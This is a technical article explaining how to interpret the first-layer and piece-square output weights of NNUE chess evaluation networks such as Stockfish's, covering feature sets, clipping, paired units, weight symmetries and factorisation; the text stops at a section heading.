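# Interpreting the piece-square input weights of NNUE chess networks

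## How an NNUE network evaluates a chess position

An NNUE, or efficiently updatable neural network, is a small neural network that scores positions in chess and related board games. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, uses one, and so do most of its rivals. An engine chooses its moves by searching through millions of possible continuations and quickly estimating which side stands better at the end of each. Programmers call this estimate, which involves no further search, the static evaluation, and usually express it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value.

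Nearly all the weights in an NNUE are in its first layer. In the basic design, each weight belongs to a simple statement about the board, such as "my knight is on f3 and my king is on g1". These weights closely resemble the entries of a piece-square table, which chess programmers wrote by hand for decades and any chess player can read. Whether the weights can be read in the same way depends on what the network does with them afterwards.

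### The piece-square table

A piece-square table gives a type of piece a value on each of the 64 squares. Here is one for a white knight, in centipawns, with made-up but typical figures:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −45 | −30 | −20 | −15 | −15 | −20 | −30 | −45 |
| 7 | −30 | −15 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −15 | −30 |
| 6 | −20 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 | −20 |
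| 5 | −15 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| 4 | −15 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| 3 | −20 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 | −20 |
| 2 | −30 | −15 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −15 | −30 |
| 1 | −45 | −30 | −20 | −15 | −15 | −20 | −30 | −45 |

A knight attacks eight squares from the centre but only two from a corner, so it is better placed in the centre than on the rim. Piece-square tables commonly score knights this way. One table, from a forum contest whose first results PK reported in *Piece/square table challenge*, ranges from −40 in the corners to +26 on the four central squares.

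The simplest evaluation adds up the entries for one side's pieces and subtracts the entries for the other's. When a piece moves, the engine can update the total by adding the value of the new square and subtracting the value of the old one, as explained in UC Irvine's lecture notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997). In the table above, Ng1–f3 takes the knight from −30 to +15, so the score rises by 45 centipawns.

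A person can read a piece-square table directly because each entry is the full amount that a piece on that square adds to the score, whatever else is on the board. If the entry for a knight on f3 is 45, a knight there adds 45 in every position. A player who thinks this is too high can lower it by 10 and know exactly how every score the engine computes will change.

The same property makes the table crude, since a knight on f3 is worth more in some positions than in others. Engine programmers therefore combined their tables with other terms. A teaching page from the University of Vermont reproduces the middlegame part of Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, generally known as the classical evaluation. It adds up piece values, the piece-square table, material imbalance, pawns, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), threats, passed pawns, space, the king, and a few other terms. For most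 of these, the code calculates White's value and subtracts the value for the same board with the colours swapped. Some of the terms are complicated, but each has a name, and anyone can check how much of a score came from mobility.

### From shogi to Stockfish

Programmers of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, had instead made the tables much larger. Kunihito Hoki's engine Bonanza used piece-square tables that depended on where the king stood, and by 2018 most strong shogi programs scored positions by summing table entries for combinations of three pieces. Such an evaluation is fast but linear, meaning that each combination adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. Nasu (2018), in *EUNN*, proposed a neural network that could run at about the same speed on an ordinary processor and was not limited to adding fixed amounts.

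These engines need fast evaluation because their search examines so many positions. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, points out that a network taking a tenth of a second per position would limit an engine to ten positions a second, whereas Stockfish 8 examined 70 million. Nasu's design gains speed by exploiting how little each move changes the board. Its input encoding, which came from shogi, represents each piece's position relative to the king. This relationship matters a great deal in shogi because players surround their king with defending pieces, and captured pieces can return to play against it. According to Klein, people found by trial that the same encoding works in chess, but nobody has a satisfying theoretical explanation of why.

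Hisayori Noda, a Japanese programmer, put Nasu's network into a version of Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept. The official engine adopted it on 6 August 2020. The Stockfish team measured a gain over the classical evaluation of 93 Elo rating points in a 60,000-game match and 89 in a 40,000-game match, even though the engine searched more slowly with the network. On Klein's computer, Stockfish 11 examined about 7.5 million positions a second, and Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, examined about 4.6 million.

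Klein also had several versions of Stockfish analyse an endgame that AlphaZero, DeepMind's neural-network program, went on to win with White against Stockfish 8. Stockfish 11 put White ahead by a quarter of a pawn, and Stockfish 12 by 1.04 pawns. These figures come from a few minutes of search, so they are not pure static evaluations, but a gap of that size suggests that Stockfish 12's network detected something about the position that the hand-written terms missed. The network has no named terms that would identify what it detected.

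For a while the engine used both evaluations, the network for positions where material was roughly level and the classical code for the rest. The developers deleted the classical code in July 2023, on the 11th according to Soszynski's *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. They gave their reasons in the commit message (the note that accompanies a change to the code), which is on Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. The classical code made up about a quarter of the engine and was worth roughly 2 Elo. The developers had kept it partly in the hope that its ideas might become further inputs to the network, but that had never happened.

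### Features

The network's inputs are yes/no statements called features. In HalfKP, the feature set of 2020, each feature combines the square of my king, the kind of a piece other than a king, and the square of that piece. There are ten kinds because ownership counts: my pawn, their pawn, my knight, their knight, and so on up to the queens. The 64 king squares, ten kinds and 64 piece squares give 40,960 combinations, but the actual number is 41,024 because the design has one extra unused slot for each king square: 64 × (64 × 10 + 1). The Chess Programming Wiki's article *Stockfish NNUE* traces the slot to shogi, where it had to do with captured pieces.

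At most 30 of those 41,024 features are on at any time, one for each piece on the board except the kings. A feature with my king on g1 can be on only while my king is there. HalfKP thus amounts to 64 sets of piece-square tables, and the king's square determines which set applies. Programmers call a group of king squares that share a set a "king bucket", and in HalfKP each square is its own bucket.

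The network builds two lists of active features, one from White's perspective and one from Black's. It turns the board round for Black so that each player's own pawns advance in the same direction. A white knight is "my knight" in White's list and "their knight" in Black's. Both lists use the same table of weights, which halves what the network has to learn and means that no weight is specific to White or Black.

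The way the board is turned for Black can mislead anyone who reads the weights. HalfKP rotated it by 180 degrees, another convention inherited from shogi, so a black king on b8 counted as a king on g1. The HalfKP weights for "my king on g1" were therefore trained on two rather different situations, White's king castled kingside and Black's king on the queenside. Since May 2021 the board has been flipped top to bottom instead (Sobczyk, 2021, *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606*), so a black king on g8 now shares its weights with a white king on g1, as a chess player would expect.

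The same change made the kings themselves into features, which HalfKP had left out. Three months later came the feature set called HalfKAv2_hm. Its last two letters stand for horizontal mirroring: whenever a player's king is on the a, b, c or d file, the code reflects the whole board left to right for that player's perspective, so that the king always lands on the e to h files. That leaves 32 king buckets, each made of a square and its mirror image, and the count becomes

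64 piece squares × 11 kinds × 32 king buckets = 22,528 features.

There are eleven kinds of piece rather than twelve because the two kings share one. The bucket already fixes the square of the player's own king, so a king feature on that square must represent that king, and a king feature on any other square must represent the opponent's. The feature for the player's own king is therefore on whenever its bucket is in use, and its weights act as a constant for that king position.

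Mirroring loses some information, because a king on c1 with a knight on f3 uses the same weights as a king on f1 with a knight on c3. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, says that mirroring halved the first layer while keeping enough knowledge for the network to play well. The loss is small because the rules of chess do not distinguish left from right except in castling, and the network has no input for castling rights. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, by cp4space, notes that it also has no input for whether a pawn has just moved two squares. A position and its left-right mirror image therefore produce identical features and hence identical scores. Stockfish has since added other kinds of input, beginning in November 2025 with threat inputs, which indicate when one piece attacks or defends another.

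### From features to a score

Each feature has its own list of weights, one for every hidden unit. In the network of 2020 there were 256 hidden units per perspective, so a feature such as "my king on g1, my knight on f3" came with 256 whole numbers, some positive and some negative. To evaluate a position the engine takes the lists belonging to all the active features and adds them up, unit by unit, together with a fixed starting value for each unit, the bias:

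accumulator = bias + sum of the weight lists of all active features.

The resulting 256 running totals for White's perspective and 256 for Black's form the accumulator. Each hidden unit in effect has its own set of piece-square tables, one for each combination of kind of piece and king bucket, and its total is the sum of the entries that apply.

The clipped ReLU, an activation function with no counterpart in a piece-square table, then replaces negative totals with 0 and totals above 127 with 127, and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a newly active feature has a weight of 40 for some unit. If the unit's total was 20, its output rises from 20 to 60. If the total was −50, the output stays at 0, and if it was 100, the output rises only from 100 to 127.

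Ronald de Man, who ported the network to another version of the engine, explains the next steps in *Stockfish NNUE*. The code puts the 256 clipped values for the player to move before the opponent's 256, which is how the network takes account of whose turn it is. The next layer computes 32 weighted sums of all 512 values, adds biases, divides by 64 and clips again to the range from 0 to 127. Another layer does the same with those 32 values to produce 32 new ones. A final weighted sum turns these into a single number, and dividing it by 16 gives the network's score. The engine then makes a few adjustments, such as shrinking the score towards zero as the game nears a draw by fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

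Nearly all of that network's parameters are in its first layer, which has 256 × 41,024 = 10,502,144 weights. The rest of the network has about 17,500 parameters. Later versions have the same general design but are larger. Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a source file from 2025, sets 3,072 hidden units per perspective. With 22,528 features, this gives about 69 million first-layer weights, while the later layers have only 15 and 32 units.

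Two additions from May 2021 matter for interpreting the weights. The engine now has eight sets of later layers and picks one by the number of pieces on the board, with one set for 29 to 32 pieces, another for 25 to 28, and so on. The first layer also has a piece-square output, eight numbers per feature that contribute to the score without passing through the later layers.

### One move, worked through

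Take the starting position and the move Ng1–f3 in a network with HalfKAv2_hm. White's king is on e1. Black's is on e8, which becomes e1 once the board is flipped for Black's perspective, and neither king needs mirroring. From Black's side the white knight is "their knight", and its squares g1 and f3 turn into g8 and f6. Four features change:

| Perspective | Switches off: subtract its weights | Switches on: add its weights |
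|---|---|---|
| White's | my king e1, my knight g1 | my king e1, my knight f3 |
| Black's | my king e1, their knight g8 | my king e1, their knight f6 |

In each half of the accumulator, White's and Black's, the engine subtracts the first list of weights from the running totals and adds the second. The old piece-square table was updated the same way, but with one number in place of each long list. "Efficiently updatable" refers to this update rule. A capture requires one more subtraction in each half, for the piece that disappears. By the count in cp4space, two or three such operations replace up to 30 for adding up all the active features from scratch, or 41,024 for an ordinary multiplication that doesn't skip the zeros. Only the first layer benefits; the engine has to compute the later layers in full for each position, so they have to be small.

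The training code also gives each feature a number, which locates its weights in the file. The number is 704 times the king bucket (704 is 11 kinds of piece times 64 squares), plus 64 times the kind of piece, plus the square. With White's king on e1 (bucket 31), moving White's knight ("my knight", kind 2) from g1 (square 6) to f3 (square 21) turns off feature 21,958 and turns on feature 21,973.

King moves take the most computation. If White later castles and the king goes to g1, all of White's features change at once, because each one includes the king's square. The engine must then rebuild White's half from the weights of a different bucket. The knight is still on f3, but it now contributes the list of weights for "my king g1, my knight f3", which the design does not require to be similar to the list for a king on e1.

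### How the weights are learned

A training program sets the network's weights automatically. It runs the network on positions paired with target scores, compares each output with its target, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of positions.

The training targets come from chess engines. For the first networks, the Stockfish team had the engine search millions of positions to a moderate depth and used the resulting scores as targets, so the network learned to predict the search score without searching. For the May 2021 version, the data had grown to 64 billion positions, which the Stockfish network of the day had helped to score. Stockfish later turned to Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a far larger neural network that learned by playing against itself. Klein found that Stockfish was training on Leela's games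 and scores by 2022. In announcing version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team mentioned hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. The target can also include the result of the game. In the second stage of the August 2021 training, the search score had a weight of 0.8 and the game result a weight of 0.2.

Some king positions are rare, so the weights specific to them train slowly. During training, the program therefore adds a second group of features that ignore my king's position and record only, for example, that my knight is on f3. When training ends, it adds the weights of these general features to those of the specific ones and drops the general group. Every king bucket's entry for a knight on f3 thus contains a shared part, learned from all positions with a knight there, and a part that belongs to that bucket alone, so some similarity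 between the tables for neighbouring king squares is to be expected.

The training targets include no labels for chess concepts such as an exposed king, a passed pawn or the weakness of a knight on the edge of the board. If the weights contain anything that corresponds to these concepts, it is there because it helped to predict a score.

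## What the mathematics allows a single weight to mean

An entry of 15 for a knight on f3 in a piece-square table means that the knight adds 15 centipawns. If someone says that a first-layer weight in an NNUE corresponds to a chess concept, such as a well-placed knight or a safe king, they could mean any of four things:

- A person who looks at the weight alongside its neighbours recognises a pattern from chess.
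- The weight predicts how much the score changes when the piece appears on the square.
- Editing the weight changes the engine's play in the way the concept would suggest.
- The weight has the same effect in every position, or nearly every position.

All four are true of a table entry, but in a network some can be true without the others. For example, a hidden unit's knight weights might peak in the centre of the board even though the unit is inactive in most positions. Learning whether such patterns exist requires examining trained networks, but much of the rest follows from algebra alone.

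### One knight and one hidden unit

Take the feature "my king on g1, my knight on f3" and call its weight for one hidden unit w. Let s be the unit's total without the knight, meaning the bias plus the weights of all the other active features. In the training program the clipped ReLU has limits of 0 and 1 instead of the engine's 0 and 127. Adding the knight changes the unit's output by

clip(s + w) − clip(s).

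If w is 0.4, the result depends on s:

| Total from everything else (s) | Output without the knight | Output with the knight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The weight is the same in each row, but the other pieces determine how much it changes the unit's output. In any position, a positive weight never lowers that output, and the output never changes by more than the size of the weight.

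Clipping also lets a unit respond to a combination of pieces. Suppose a unit has a bias of −1 and, with my king on g1, weights of 0.5 for my pawns on f2, g2 and h2. With all three pawns on those squares, the total is 0.5. With only two, it is 0, and so is the unit's output. A chess player would say that this unit detects an intact pawn shield, which depends on all three weights and the bias, so no single weight represents it. Reading the g2 pawn's weight of 0.5 as that pawn's value would be wrong whenever one of the other two had moved, because the g2 pawn would then add nothing to the output.

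### From the unit to the score

Whether a higher output is good for the player depends on the weight that the next layer gives it. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer whose outputs go straight into a weighted sum. The chess engine Renegade has used a network like this, with 1,600 hidden units per perspective and 14 king buckets. If the outgoing weight is +50 centipawns, the knight in the table above adds 0, 20 or 10 centipawns through this unit, and if it is −50, the knight subtracts the same amounts. A first-layer weight of +0.4 therefore can't be called good or bad unless the outgoing weight is known.

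With v for the outgoing weight, the knight's whole effect is

change in score = sum over all units of v × [clip(s + w) − clip(s)],

where each unit has its own v, s and w. The knight also counts in the opponent's half of the accumulator, so in Renegade's case the sum has 3,200 terms. The weights do set limits on the total. Adding up all the positive products v × w gives the most the knight could add, and adding up the negative ones gives the most it could cost. These limits can be far apart. Suppose the knight has a weight of 0.4 into each of two units, A with an outgoing weight of +50 and B with −50. In a position where A's other inputs sum to 0.3 and B's to −0.5, the knight is worth +20. Exchange the two sums and it is worth −20.

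Multiplying the two layers of weights together and ignoring the clipping would reduce each feature to one number and the network to a piece-square table. In the example this number is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × (−50) = 0, which suggests that the knight doesn't matter. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) used the same technique on an image-recognition network and called the products expanded weights. They often found them helpful, but some cancelled in the same way. Certain units that detect boundaries respond to fine texture on either side, and their expanded weights came out near zero because earlier units excite them in one case and inhibit them in the other. The paper suggests looking instead at the effect in a particular example, or sorting many examples into the main cases.

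In Stockfish each hidden unit has many outgoing weights. The second layer of the 2025 network computes 16 sums. There are eight sets of later layers, and each value the first layer passes on can enter them in two places, depending on whose turn it is, so each value has 16 × 8 × 2 = 256 outgoing weights. These weights are not entirely independent, because the training program gives the eight sets a common part in the second layer. One of the 16 sums goes straight to the score, and the other 15 pass through more layers with their own clipping, so increasing a hidden unit's value can raise the score in one position and lower it in another. Stockfish (2026) doubled the 16 sums to 32 in February, after the first layer had become much narrower.

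The threat inputs, which were the reason the first layer had shrunk, also complicate the meaning of a piece-square weight. According to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), they work alongside the piece-square features instead of replacing them. A knight arriving on f3 might attack a pawn on e5 and block the queen on d1 from attacking a rook on h5. It would then switch on its own piece-square feature and one threat feature, and switch off another threat feature. If their weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, the unit's total rises by 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3, ignoring any other pieces the knight affects. In such a network, the piece-square weight is only part of the knight's contribution, even before clipping.

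### Hidden units multiplied in pairs

Stockfish's newer networks also multiply hidden units together in pairs. The network splits the units for each player's perspective into two halves, clips them all, and multiplies each unit in one half by the unit at the same position in the other. With 3,072 units per perspective, this gives 1,536 products. The later layers receive only the products.

Let a and b be the totals of two paired units without the knight, and let the knight's weights into them be w₁ and w₂. As long as neither unit reaches a limit, the knight changes the product by

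(a + w₁)(b + w₂) − ab = w₁b + w₂a + w₁w₂.

If w₂ is 0, the change is w₁ × b, so the partner unit works like a volume control. With w₁ = 0.4, the knight adds nothing when b is 0 and the full 0.4 when b is 1. When both weights are non-zero, the direction of the effect can change as well. Here are two positions with w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = −0.3:

| a and b without the knight | Product | a and b with the knight | Product | Change |
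|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | +0.18 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.11 |

The same two weights raise the product in one position and lower it in the other. The sign of the weight determines the direction of any change in a single clipped unit, but when a pair's weights have opposite signs, the direction of the change in their product depends on the position.

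Multiplying the two sums also gives every pair of active features its own term, which a piece-square table lacks. If the knight's weights are 0.4 and 0.1 and those of a bishop on g2 are 0.2 and 0.3, their joint term is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14, which counts only when both pieces are on those squares. Since each feature already includes the king's square, the term depends on three pieces, like the entries in the large shogi tables that NNUE replaced. The network computes all these terms from two weights per feature in each pair of units instead of storing them separately, so changing one weight changes the feature's joint terms with every other piece.

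Large language models contain a similar multiplication, the gated linear unit, which *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (Tajima, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes as an essential component of the leading models. A gated linear unit has separate weights for a "gate" and for the "value" that the gate scales. Stockfish's network treats both members of a pair in the same way, so neither has a distinct role as gate or value.

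### Changes that leave every score the same

Some changes to the weights have no effect on any score, so we can't learn anything about chess from a property of the weights that such a change can alter. The simplest such change is reordering the units. If units 17 and 203 swap places and their outgoing weights move with them, every score stays the same. In networks with paired units, whole pairs can swap in the same way. A unit's number therefore has no meaning, and two training runs could produce the same units in different places. Anyone comparing two networks has to match up their units first.

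The two units in a pair can also be swapped without changing the later layers, because a × b equals b × a. A network with 1,536 pairs therefore has 2^1,536 equivalent versions from these swaps alone. If the knight weights in the first half of the units looked different from those in the second half, the difference would have come from the training run and not from anything needed to compute the score.

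The kings allow a different kind of change. In HalfKAv2_hm, exactly one "my king" feature and exactly one "their king" feature are active from each player's perspective. Adding 0.1 to a unit's weights for "my king" in all 32 buckets and subtracting 0.1 from its bias therefore leaves the total the same in every position. Within a single bucket, adding a constant to the weights for every square of the opponent's king and subtracting it from the weight for "my king" also leaves the total unchanged. Each hidden unit has 33 independent adjustments of this kind, one involving the bias and one for each bucket. A weight of +0.2 for "their king on g8" therefore has no meaning by itself, but the difference between it and the weight for "their king on e8" in the same bucket does.

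Knight weights lack this freedom because the number of knights varies. Adding 0.1 to every "my knight" weight and subtracting 0.2 from the bias changes nothing while I have two knights, but once I lose one, the total is 0.1 too low. If a legal position with a knight on f3 would still be legal without it, then in a network with only piece-square features, the unit's totals with and without the knight differ by exactly the knight's weight. That weight therefore can't change unless at least one of the totals does. An extra input that was on exactly when a piece-square feature was on would restore the freedom, since only the sum of the two weights would affect the total. In version 19, Stockfish dropped redundant threat features and added features for pairs of pawns.

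The training data can still leave knight weights poorly determined. If nearly all the positions have two knights on each side, the adjustment above barely increases the training error. H. G. Muller raised a related problem in a 2021 forum discussion, arguing that games between strong players stay roughly balanced, so a network trained on them could set every piece value to zero and still predict well. In *None-GPL NNUE probing code* (Shawul and McMonigle, 2021), Shawul agreed and added that tying every feature to a king square made piece values 64 times harder to learn. A network he had trained from scratch by reinforcement learning failed to learn piece values, even though it had visibly picked up more advanced features.

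In the 2020 design, which had no multiplied pairs, one could reverse the signs of all of a hidden unit's incoming weights without changing the network's evaluations. The full change also replaces the unit's bias with 1 minus the bias, reverses the signs of its outgoing weights, and adds the old outgoing weights to the next layer's biases. If a knight originally raised the unit's output from 0.3 to 0.7 with an outgoing weight of +50, it now lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.3 with a weight of −50, and still adds 20 centipawns. A map of such a unit's knight weights could therefore appear with its highs and lows exchanged and belong to an equally good copy of the network. Multiplied pairs rule this out, because reversing one member changes the product in a way that the later layers cannot undo.

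The sizes of the weights are also partly arbitrary. If neither member of a pair ever reached the upper limit of 1, doubling all the weights and the bias of one and halving those of the other would leave their product unchanged. Real units may sometimes reach the limit, so this holds only approximately, but it is still a reason not to rank units by the size of their weights alone.

### The part that all king squares share

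Within one unit, the weights for a knight on f3 in different king buckets are related because of the general features that the training program adds, a method known as factorisation. While training lasts, each weight is a sum:

weight for (king bucket, piece, square) = part for that bucket alone + part shared by all buckets.

If the shared part for a knight on f3 ends at 0.3 and the part for a king on g1 at 0.1, the finished network stores their sum, 0.4. The merging is exact because the first layer only adds weights before it clips, so adding 0.3 and 0.1 separately gives the same result as adding 0.4.

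According to Stockfish's *Features*, the bucket parts start from the usual random values and the shared parts from zero. In the source code for HalfKP, the older feature set (*halfkp.py*), each weight also included a third part that depended only on the king's square. The network added this part once for every non-king piece on the board, so it worked as a bonus or penalty per piece for having the king there.

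McMonigle found that factorisation let networks with king-dependent features learn piece values almost as easily as networks whose features ignore the king. But some of the random starting values remained in features that rarely occurred in training. A strange weight for a rare king position may therefore be a random starting value that training hardly changed, rather than a discovery about chess or a mistake that training introduced.

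The finished file contains only the sums. Nobody can recover the shared part exactly from them, because 0.3 + 0.1 and 0.2 + 0.2 give the same weight. Averaging the weights for a knight on f3 over all 32 buckets gives the shared part plus the average of the 32 bucket parts, which is a good estimate of the shared part if the bucket parts roughly cancel out. Doing the same for every piece and square gives each hidden unit one piece-square table instead of 32.

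The following invented weights, for a knight on f3 in a single unit with just four king squares, show what an average can hide:

| My king | Weight | Difference from average | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 60% |
| h1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 15% |
| e1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 24% |
| g7 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 1% |

The plain average of the four weights is 0.30, which is not close to any of them. Weighting each king square by how often it occurs gives 0.46. The plain average is probably nearer to the shared part when many of the buckets are rare, because training changes the parts specific to those buckets very little. The weighted average better describes the unit in ordinary games. A single value for a knight on f3 is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which average it is.

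Buckets with little training data are common enough to matter. In a discussion of how to group king squares in *Thoughts on "Zero" training of NNUEs* (Jenkins and Muller, 2024), a programmer using the name jdart warned that if the king is seldom on f6 in the data, that part of the first layer gets no training. Muller thought grouping worked because kings avoid large areas of the board while their safety still matters, so the network needs precise king squares only around the castled positions. Clipping can also leave weights untrained, which is harder to notice. If a unit's weight for "my king on e4" is so negative that the unit stays at 0 whenever the king is there, its other weights in that bucket have no effect. Training can't adjust them, because a small change in them wouldn't change the error, but they are still included in the average.

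Because HalfKAv2_hm mirrors the board, "f3" in the averaged table means f3 when the player's king is on the e to h files and c3 when it is on the a to d files. If the table gives different values for f3 and c3, the difference is between the half of the board with the king and the other half. In *NNUE Weight Symmetry*, Klamath233 was puzzled not to find symmetrical weights in the network of Pikafish, a Chinese chess engine, since Chinese chess starts from a symmetrical position. A reply explained that the code mirrors the board only when the king is off the middle file. When the king is on that file, nothing forces the left and right weights to match.

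Some evidence suggests that king squares can share weights with little loss of playing strength. In *NNUE Question* (2021), Shawul reported that he had used mirroring and grouping to reduce 64 king squares to 16, which left a quarter of the weights to train and barely reduced playing strength. Sobczyk, in *King buckets for NN evaluation*, looked back at his old tests and found practically no effect on strength. But these programmers trained new networks with fewer buckets, so the other weights could adapt. Averaging the buckets of a finished network doesn't allow this, and their results don't show that the network would play as well afterwards.

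Factorisation and mirroring also determine which positions a single edit affects. Raising the weight for "my king on g1, my knight on f3" changes the total for White's king on g1 with a knight on f3, for White's king on b1 with a knight on c3, and for the Black equivalents, g8 with f6 and b8 with c6. It has no effect when the king is on h1. To raise the engine's score for knights on f3 in general, someone would have to change the weights in all 32 buckets. Even then, the score would change only where the unit was between its limits and, in a paired network, only where its partner was above 0.

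### Named inputs and spread-out meanings

The best argument for reading the weights anyway is that they directly multiply inputs whose meaning is known, such as "my knight on f3". Voss and colleagues note that researchers commonly publish pictures of the first-layer weights of image networks, because those weights apply directly to the red, green and blue of the image. To read a deeper layer, one must first work out what its inputs represent. Nearly all of an NNUE's parameters are in the first layer, where this step is unnecessary.

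The computation after the first layer can also be short. In the 2026 forum thread *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation*, Radu guessed that if the network learns anything of substance, most of it is in the lists of weights attached to the features, since the later layers are so small. Chris Bao replied that the later layers aren't strictly necessary, because an engine can clip the accumulator and take a weighted sum. Aleks Peshkov added that a version with only 64 hidden units had beaten Stockfish's full classical evaluation. A person could look through 64 units one at a time, and might well find something like the pawn-shield unit described above.

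Each input has a known meaning, so a unit's input weights show which pieces raise its total. But its outgoing weights determine whether a higher total helps or harms the player. The pawn-shield unit could feed a bonus for a safe king, a penalty for a king with no escape from a back-rank check, or both, depending on which other units are active. Voss and colleagues make the same point about networks in general, that weights mean little until one knows what they connect.

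A more serious difficulty is that a concept may not have its own unit. Suppose a network computes the exposure of my king, E, and the strength of my passed pawns, P, each a sum over pieces that ranges from 0 to 0.3. It could use one unit for each, but it could equally well use one unit for 0.3 + E + P and another for 0.3 + E − P. Both totals stay within the units' limits, and the next layer can recover E by adding the two outputs and P by subtracting them. A knight that lowers E by 0.1 and raises P by 0.1 then has a weight of 0 in the first unit and −0.2 in the second. Anyone reading only the first unit would conclude that the knight has nothing to do with king safety or passed pawns, when it affects both.

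Interpretability researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Voss and colleagues found such units in image networks and connect them with a practical problem. They usually study the largest weights because there are too many small ones to examine, and they don't know how much of the explanation the small ones contain. An NNUE has the same problem. If 3,000 units each change the score by 0.01 centipawns in the same direction, together they change it by 30 centipawns, which a list of the ten largest weights would not show.

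The first of two replies is that clipping gives the individual units a special status. In a purely linear network, one could mix the units in endless ways without changing any score, so the choice of units would be arbitrary. An NNUE clips each unit separately, so mixing them generally changes the scores. Sharing two concepts between two units, as in the example, works only while both units stay within their limits. There is therefore some reason to expect a concept that depends on a threshold, such as the intact pawn shield, to appear in its own unit. Experiments would have to show how often this happens.

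The other reply is to look for combinations of weights that recur across many units, instead of reading units one at a time. Voss and colleagues found that a few such components can sometimes account for the weights of a whole group of units. They also note that a component can itself mix several meanings, and that it no longer lines up with the individual units to which the network applies its activation function. In an NNUE, even an easily interpreted component of the knight weights would still affect the score only through hundreds or thousands of separately clipped units.

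## The weights that feed the evaluation directly

The piece-square output, which the code calls PSQT, bypasses the later layers, so most of these difficulties don't apply to it. The engine adds up its weights, as it once added up the entries of a piece-square table, and no activation function clips or multiplies the total. Each of the 22,528 features has eight of these weights, which makes 180,224 in all, about a quarter of one percent of the number leading to the hidden units in the 2025 network.

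### The change of May 2021

The engine uses only one of a feature's eight weights at a time, selecting it by piece count, as it does the later layers. A knight on f3 can therefore have one value in the opening and another in the endgame. The classical evaluation also had separate middlegame and endgame values, but it blended them gradually, whereas the network switches between weights at fixed piece counts.

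Sobczyk explained that the new output let the network learn piece values more directly. The previous network's scores had been too close to zero when one side had far more material. The Chessprogramming wiki likewise describes the output as a way to learn unbalanced material better.

Clipping is a likely cause of the old problem. Once an extra queen has pushed a hidden unit to its upper limit, a second extra queen can't raise it further, and the later layers have limits too. The piece-square output has no limit, so two extra queens can add twice as much as one. The piece-square output also simplifies training. To raise the value of a knight on f3, the training program can change one weight per king bucket and piece-count range instead of coordinating changes to hundreds of hidden units.

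The new network beat the old one by 21.7 ± 3.4 Elo over 10,000 games in which each player had 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. With 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move, the gain was 5.9 ± 1.7 Elo over 20,000 games. Sobczyk also reports two tests with eight processor threads instead of one. The new network won 1,610 games and lost 1,452 out of 34,272 at 20 seconds, and won 1,262 and lost 1,214 out of 45,544 at 60 seconds. The 60-second eight-thread test was only meant to rule out a loss of strength.

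These results measure several changes together. The same commit also doubled the hidden units from 256 to 512 per perspective, added the kings as features, changed how the board is turned for Black, and introduced the eight sets of later layers. Sobczyk gives no result for the piece-square output alone, so its contribution to playing strength is unknown.

### From two sums to one score

The engine adds up the piece-square weights of the active features once for White's perspective and once for Black's. The training code then combines the two sums with the result of the later layers:

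score = later layers + (White's sum − Black's sum) × ½ if White is to move

score = later layers + (White's sum − Black's sum) × (−½) if Black is to move

The sign changes because the network scores a position from the point of view of the player to move.

Suppose the only piece besides the kings is a white knight on f3, the kings' own weights are 0, and the knight's weights still have the values they had at the start of training. Its weight is then +781 in White's list and −781 in Black's. With White to move, the piece-square part of the score is

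(781 − (−781)) × ½ = 1,562 × ½ = 781.

With Black to move it is −781. The knight appears in both lists, so without the ½ it would count twice.

Like the hidden units, the piece-square output has a bias, but the bias has no effect because both perspectives use the same one. If it were 20, White's sum would be 801 and Black's −761, and the difference would still be 1,562. The training program initializes the bias to 0, and according to a comment in the code, it might drift slightly without changing anything.

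The piece-square part can't include a bonus for having the move. Such a bonus would have to help whichever player was to move, but this part of the score only changes sign when the turn passes. In the starting position, where Black's pieces mirror White's, the two sums are equal and the piece-square part is exactly 0, so any advantage for moving first has to come from the later layers.

The formula also shows that a white knight's value on f3 comes from two entries:

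value = ½ × (entry for "my knight f3" − entry for "their knight f6").

The first entry depends on where White's king is and the second on where Black's is. If the entries are 800 and −760, the knight is worth 780. If Black's king moves to a square where the second entry is −740, the knight's value falls to 770. Each king's position contributes separately to the value, so the table can't encode an extra bonus for a particular combination of king positions.

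Reading only the "my knight" entries can therefore mislead. Adding 30 to the entries for "my knight f3" and "their knight f6" in every king bucket, and to "my knight c3" and "their knight c6" because of the mirroring, changes no score. The knight in the example is still worth ½ × (830 − (−730)) = 780, but f3 and c3 would look brighter in a picture of the "my knight" entries. A picture of half the difference between the two entries would not change. Training starts with the two as exact opposites, and they may stay close to that, but the formula doesn't force them to.

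Editing these weights also has predictable effects. Raising the "my knight f3" entry for a king on g1 and a given range of piece counts by 20 adds exactly 10 to White's score, before the engine's final adjustments, in every position with White's king on g1, a White knight on f3 and a piece count in that range. No edit to a single hidden-unit weight has such a predictable effect.

### Values put in by hand

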